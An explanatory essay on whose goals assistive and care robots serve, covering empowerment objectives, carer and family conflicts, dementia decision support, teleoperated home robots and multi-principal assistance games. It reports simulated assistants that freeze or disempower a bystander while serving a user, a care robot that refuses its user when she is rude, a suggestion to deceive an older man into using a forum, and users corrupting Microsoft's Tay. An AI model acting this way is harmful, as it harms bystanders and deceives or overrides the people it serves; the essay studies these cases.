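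Giving the user more influence can also leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with movable boxes. They trained four types of assistant to help only the user, and tested each on 100 layouts. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the type, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. For assistants that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%.

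The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that disrupted the user's goal. Assistants that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to interfere with the bystander. In preliminary tests, rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment reduced the harm to the bystander but also lowered the user's reward.

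*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that empowerment also doesn't account for the limits of people's reasoning or whether they achieve their goals. A menu of 64 dishes gives a diner 6 bits of empowerment, but a tired diner might prefer a choice of three. The paper proposes measuring a person's power by their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want.

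### Does a robot that serves options still take its goal from the user?

A robot that maximises the user's options gets its goal from its designer, who decided that the user should be able to bring about as many futures as possible. The robot pursues this goal whatever the user wants, so strictly speaking it is not subordinate in its goal.

This matters most when a person wants to close off options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. A user who is trying to give up sweets might ask the robot to throw out the cake, but a robot that only preserved options would have a reason to keep it.

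Preserving options is easier to defend when the user can override it. Before the diner has decided, the robot can put out a spoon and keep both dishes available. Once they ask for soup, it should bring the soup, even though that leaves them with fewer options. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which could work roughly this way.

Someone who nearly always wants soup would find it tiresome if the robot waited for their decision every evening. They could tell the robot to start heating soup at six unless they say otherwise. The robot would then act early for a goal that the user had set.

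## Whose goal counts when several people are involved?

Most formal models of assistance represent only one person's goal. If a user tells the robot to start the soup at six and someone else needs the stove then, a robot using such a model would heat the soup and treat the other person as an obstacle.

Newman and colleagues assign each person a role. A *target of assistance* is a person whose goals the robot serves, and if there are several, their goals are equally important. An *interactant* is anyone else involved. The robot should show interactants the same consideration that any robot should show the people around it, but it doesn't work towards their goals.

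At the restaurant, the diner with the spinal cord injury is the target and the friends are interactants. The arm has to avoid hitting the friends, but it doesn't have to make sure they get any potatoes. If it also serves them from a shared dish, they become targets too, and two targets may want the last potato. A designer can mix the roles, for instance by treating the friend in the next seat as a target and the friends across the table as interactants.

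A person can use the robot without being a target. In one system in the review, a remote repairer uses a robot to point out parts to a local repairer. Both interact with the robot, but only the local repairer is a target.

A robot that balances the goals of everyone at the table has to sense and plan for all of them. A simpler arm can leave the balancing to the diner, who might, for example, tell it to give a friend the last potato. This keeps the diner in charge but gives them another task during dinner. If everyone at the table is a target of the robot's help, it has to help them all reach their separate goals, which Newman and colleagues consider nearly impossible because the goals conflict.

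### Teachers, therapists and the people they work with

Suppose a tutoring robot has 20 minutes with a pupil who has to learn fractions but would rather talk about dinosaurs, and they spend 15 of those minutes on dinosaurs. The lesson mostly failed if the robot takes its goal from the teacher, but it went rather well if the robot takes its goal from the pupil.

Many educational robots avoid this choice by making the teacher's material more enjoyable, for example with a puppet show. One project in the review gave more weight to the pupil's goals. Its robot looked like a fellow pupil, and children used it unsupervised when they felt like it. Other robots mainly serve the teacher. If a robot takes half the class so that the teacher has fewer pupils to look after, the pupils are only interactants, and their views about being taught by a robot are not a direct concern.

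"Interactant" seems the wrong word for these pupils. The eating arm only has to keep out of the friends' way, whereas the tutoring robot is meant to change what the pupils know. People a robot works on have a stronger claim to a say than people who are only nearby, even if the robot is there to help someone else.

Therapy raises the same problem. A therapist may prescribe 30 arm lifts for a patient who wants to stop after 20 to save energy for visitors. A robot that coaxes her into doing the last ten meets the therapist's goal, but it meets hers only if she cares more about recovering than about the visit. The review also includes robots that interview patients in place of a doctor. Stroke can leave people unable to give the social signals that doctors expect, which may bias the doctor against them. The robot avoids that bias, but nobody asks the patients whether they would still prefer to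 talk to the doctor.

Newman and colleagues recommend that the robot serve the goals of both teacher and pupil, or both therapist and patient, and that conflicts between those goals be spelled out. They know of no general technical solution to the conflicts, but spelling them out is still useful because otherwise the robot will probably serve only the goals of whoever ordered it.

### Older people, their relatives and their carers

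At home, the other people involved are often relatives and paid carers. ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a companion robot for older people living at home, held 21 focus groups about such conflicts in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 38 professional carers.

They discussed four fictional users. One, Louis, is 75 and often falls. He usually gets up by himself and doesn't let the robot alert his family. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him.

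Draper, Sorell and colleagues report in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that the older participants gave a lot of weight to users' wishes. Many said that Louis could spend his money as he liked, but they were uncomfortable with letting him stop the robot from ever calling for help. They thought he was entitled to try to get up first, and that the robot should raise the alarm if he couldn't. They didn't agree on exactly when it should step in.

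A robot could make this conflict less common by asking Louis, while he is on the floor, whether he wants help now, since an instruction he gave months earlier from an armchair is weak evidence of what he wants after an hour on the floor. The decision is hard if Louis is fully conscious and still says no.

An older person's falls also affect other people. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) points out that helping an older person and helping their carers aren't the same thing. A robot that fetches someone alcohol may leave the carers with more work later. Some participants in each of the three kinds of group thought carers' interests could legitimately count.

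Louis also uses the robot to play poker online, and his relatives want to reprogram it to stop him. Some professional carers suspected the relatives of protecting their inheritance, but older participants defended the family. One said that "the children are the ones who have to pick up the pieces".

The relatives have a stake in what Louis does, but that doesn't give them an equal say over his robot. They can decide what they are willing to do. One Dutch professional carer thought the relatives could tell Louis that they couldn't go on looking after him on these terms. Louis would then face a harsh decision, but he would still be the one making it. Reprogramming the robot against his wishes would take that decision away from him.

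Participants disagreed more about a robot that tries to improve its user. Nina, aged 70, is rude to her daughter and her carers, so her robot refuses to cooperate when she is rude. This goal is mostly her daughter's. Dutch groups were fairly open to the idea, while a British participant called it infantilising, and some worried that Nina could come to harm if the robot refused her something she needed. Frank, aged 89, doesn't want to try the online fishing forum his daughter has in mind for him. One older French participant suggested manipulating him, however kindly, by pretending to press the wrong button so that he would see the forum by accident.

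Some older participants thought that people who accept a robot for their health should cooperate with it. Marie, aged 78, ignores her robot's prompts to walk, although walking would help her leg ulcers heal. Draper and colleagues argue that nobody should force her to walk, but that the provider may take the robot back if its goals were reasonable and she understood them in advance. They compare the arrangement to accepting a car on the condition of giving the neighbours lifts.

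The comparison works for someone who can manage without the car. If Marie relies on the robot to bring her drinks, the threat of losing it puts a lot of pressure on her to walk. Draper and colleagues suggest dividing the functions among several simpler robots, which would reduce that pressure. Marie could then send back the robot that tells her to walk and keep the one that brings her tea.

The focus groups show what people consider when they discuss invented cases, but not how they would behave with a robot in the house. Most participants also came from the project's existing user panels. Older people don't necessarily resist monitoring that carers want. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people rated a care robot significantly higher than professional carers did for making the home safer and for watching for falls. Across all 13 assistive functions,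 the two groups' average ratings were nearly the same, at 4.6 and 4.5.

### Does it matter who owns the robot?

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked the public about two patients who want something their doctor has advised against. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, and she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. Jack, 42, is severely obese, can't move his right side after a stroke, and asks for junk food.

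Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports on a poll with 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else did. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey thought a robot belonging to someone else should never do so. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

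This was an online poll on two cases about addiction and overeating, so the percentages may not apply to other people or other requests. The shift is still striking because Emma's thirst and illness and her doctor's advice are the same whoever paid for the robot.

Ownership is a poor guide to whose goal a care robot should serve. Many people who need a robot arm can't afford one, so an insurer, a hospital or a relative will own it. If the owner's goals took priority, these people might need an insurer's approval to choose their own dinner, while someone wealthy enough to buy a robot would not. An owner can reasonably set some conditions on a loan, such as not using the robot outdoors in the rain. Restricting what the user eats is much harder to justify, especially if the robot is their only way of getting food.

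Some respondents wanted a compromise. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together, which would give the patient some say before any disagreement arises.

### When it is hard to tell what someone wants

Emma and Jack say clearly what they want, but a person with dementia may ask for soup, forget having asked, and push the bowl away when it comes. Researchers often learn about people with dementia from others. According to *What helps, what hinders?*, people with dementia don't regularly take part in focus groups on technology, and some robot projects recruit doctors, professional carers or care home managers instead. ACCOMPANY's robot was for people without significant cognitive impairment.

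Robots for people with dementia may also serve their carers. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* describes how some carers hope that a companion robot will ease their work or give them a rest. That hope is reasonable, but a robot could fulfil it by keeping the person with dementia quiet in a chair all afternoon, whether or not that person wanted to be there.

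If a person's wishes are hard to establish, a relative or guardian can decide for them, or other people can support them to decide for themselves. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to use it. States must also provide safeguards that protect the person's rights, will and preferences, and guard against conflicts of interest and undue influence.

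In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concluded that states must replace systems in which others decide for disabled people. If real efforts to find out what someone wants have failed, the committee says decisions should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, rather than a judgement about their best interests. Not all governments accept this reading. Canada, for example, reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances.

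Deciding for someone is the easier approach to build into a robot. Suppose a daughter decides for her father, who has dementia. The robot takes its goal from her, and it must be told which decisions she may make and when her authority ends, since authority over his bank account doesn't include authority over what he eats. If he pushes the spoon away, a robot that serves only her goal has no reason to treat this as a decision rather than a difficulty in feeding him.

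Supporting the father's own decision requires much more of the robot. The goal still has to be his, so the robot has to help him form and express it. It could hold up the soup and the salad instead of asking an open question, and accept a look or a turned head as an answer. It should vary which side it holds each dish on, because he may choose whichever is nearer. His daughter could explain that "the hot one" means soup, since that would be interpreting his answer rather than giving her own. If he pushes the spoon away, the robot should treat that as refusing that spoonful, and it can offer lunch again in half an hour.

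The robot could also use what he has eaten over the years as evidence. But suppose he is a lifelong vegetarian and now reaches for a sausage. His past convictions and his present wish point to different meals, and the phrase "best interpretation" doesn't settle which should take priority. A robot that calculated a 70% probability for the sausage would be treating a moral question as a matter of prediction. The people who know him should discuss that question with him, as far as they can, before the robot serves anything.

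Neither approach means the robot should let him drink bleach. In an emergency, most people would want it to step in first and work out his wishes afterwards.

### The maker and the remote operator

People outside the home also influence a home robot. The maker writes its program, and for some robots now on sale, the maker's staff also steer it remotely. These robots are meant for the general public, but anyone who relies on one for help is in the same position as the user of an assistive arm.

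The humanoid robot NEO, from the American company 1X, is a prominent example. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, with a $499 monthly subscription to follow (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The company sold its first year's production of over 10,000 robots in five days, and in April 2026 it announced full-scale production, with the first customer deliveries planned for that year (1X, 2026).

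On its *NEO Home Robot* product page, 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default. If the robot doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. "By default" may mislead readers about the early months, though. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first.

The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, describes how owners control remote operation of 1X's robot NEO. A 1X employee in the United States wears a virtual reality headset and sees the home through the cameras in NEO's head. The owner has to schedule the session and let the operator in by voice or by phone. The light rings at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms that NEO may not enter. SMARTmania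 points out that blurring faces doesn't hide letters on the table, and that NEO can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

Other companies use remote staff too. New Atlas reports that Weave Robotics has delivered Isaac 0, a stationary robot that folds laundry, to homes and businesses in California since February 2026. It also reports that the robot combines its own software with remote control by a person and takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load. Its successor, Isaac 1, moves around the home on wheels. Fox News reports that Isaac 1 works by itself by default, but that remote staff may step in when it needs help to finish a task. If a stranger can step in when a robot has difficulty, without fresh approval from the owner, a clear signal in the room becomes even more important.

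NEO's controls give its owner a fair amount of power over the operator, but give other people in the home much less. A visiting nurse may not know what the coloured lights mean, and she hasn't agreed to anything. If a son buys the robot for his mother and keeps the app on his own phone, he may be the one who approves an operator's sessions in her home. 1X also lets owners steer NEO from anywhere, so he could presumably drive it around her home too. The person who lives with the robot should have to approve each session, whoever bought the robot.

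The operator mostly acts like an assistant, since the owner chooses the chore and the operator chooses the movements. But the session also trains 1X's software. Børnich has said that the company can't improve the product without customers' data, although, according to SMARTmania, 1X promises that the robot works for owners who don't share data. One session can get the owner's laundry folded and give 1X useful recordings, but the two goals conflict if the operator picks a slower way to fold because it produces better training data. People in the survey by Yang and colleagues felt much less in control of a robot that an outsider steered, and a second goal like this would give them a reason to feel that way.

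The maker can also limit which goals the owner may set. For example, NEO will not cook at first. That is a sensible precaution with hot pans, and it doesn't replace the owner's goal with one of the maker's, but owners who can't cook for themselves still won't get that help from the robot.

Makers sometimes have good reason not to let users decide everything. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Its makers wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users wanted it to entertain them. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues treat the makers and the users as separate principals, meaning people on whose behalf a system acts.

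### Two diners and one robot

A robot that takes its goals from several people needs a rule for weighing those goals or for picking one. Suppose Ana and Ben both need help eating and share one robot arm. Ana has a salad and Ben has hot soup. The arm can feed Ana first, feed Ben first, or alternate. The table shows how good each plan would be for each person, out of 10.

| The robot's plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two |
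|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana first | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Ben first | 4 | 9 | **13** | 4 |
| Alternate | 6 | 6 | 12 | **6** |

If the robot gives Ana and Ben equal weight and adds up the values, it feeds Ben first, because his soup would otherwise go cold. If Ana has strict priority, perhaps because the robot arm is hers, it feeds her first, and Ben's dinner matters only as a tie-breaker between plans that are equally good for Ana. If the robot tries to do as well as possible for whoever ends up worse off, it alternates between them.

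Adjusting the weights doesn't lead to the compromise. If Ana's values count with weight $w$ and Ben's with weight $1-w$, the three plans score

$$1 + 9w, \qquad 9 - 5w, \qquad 6$$

Feeding Ben first scores highest when $w$ is below about 0.57, and feeding Ana first scores highest above that. Both plans score 6.1 at the crossover, so alternating never scores highest. The robot can do better by planning over several meals. If it feeds Ben first on two evenings out of three, Ana averages 6 and Ben 6.3, which is at least as good for both of them as alternating at every meal.

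Adding the ratings also makes sense only if a 6 means the same for both diners. If Ana rated everything twice as high, the totals would be 21, 17 and 18, and the robot would feed her first. In an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) assume that each person's values add up to the same total, so nobody gains by rating everything higher. Ana could still get her way by claiming that only eating first is worth anything to her.

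In the assistance game with one person, the person has no reason to mislead the robot because both get the same reward. With two people, the robot maximises their combined reward, while each wants more for themselves. Suppose the robot learns how salty to make a shared soup by averaging the salt Ana and Ben add to their own bowls. Ana likes 2 grams and Ben likes 4, so if both are honest, the robot uses 3. Ben can get the 4 grams he likes by adding 6 to his own bowl, which raises the average to 4.

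Fickinger and colleagues show that, for a common method of learning from demonstrations, a computer can quickly work out the most effective way for a person to exaggerate their preferences. They tested this on a small simulated grid, not with people, who may be more honest or less able to calculate how to exaggerate.

No cleverer rule solves the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any rule that gives everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, has to limit the result to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. Strict priority does give everyone a best strategy, since neither Ana nor Ben gains by lying, but it leaves Ben with cold soup.

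Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging lying by making people's demonstrations affect them directly. For example, Ben might have to eat the bowl he salted. If he cares equally about that bowl and the robot's soup, and his displeasure grows with the square of the error, his best exaggeration falls from 6 grams to 4.4. They prove that with a finite number of options, people do best by being honest once they care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations. In their example of three people voting on three options, the share of possible preferences for which a dishonest vote is beneficial falls from a third to a ninth if voting has direct consequences for the voter that matter as much as the outcome.

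This works only if people get a good part of what they want through their own actions, so it offers least to those who depend most on the robot. A diner who can't lift a spoon gets no food through their own actions, and so has none to lose by misleading the robot about their tastes. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, having people take turns steering the robot. If Ana controls the arm for five bites and pretends to dislike bread, she gets no bread during her turn.

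The turns also have drawbacks. If there are few of them, the robot learns little about each person, and during each turn it serves only the person who is steering. It may also miss an acceptable compromise. If Ana and Ben each use their turns to eat first, the robot learns their favourite plans but not that both would be fairly content to alternate. To learn that, it has to ask them or see what they choose when their favourite isn't available.
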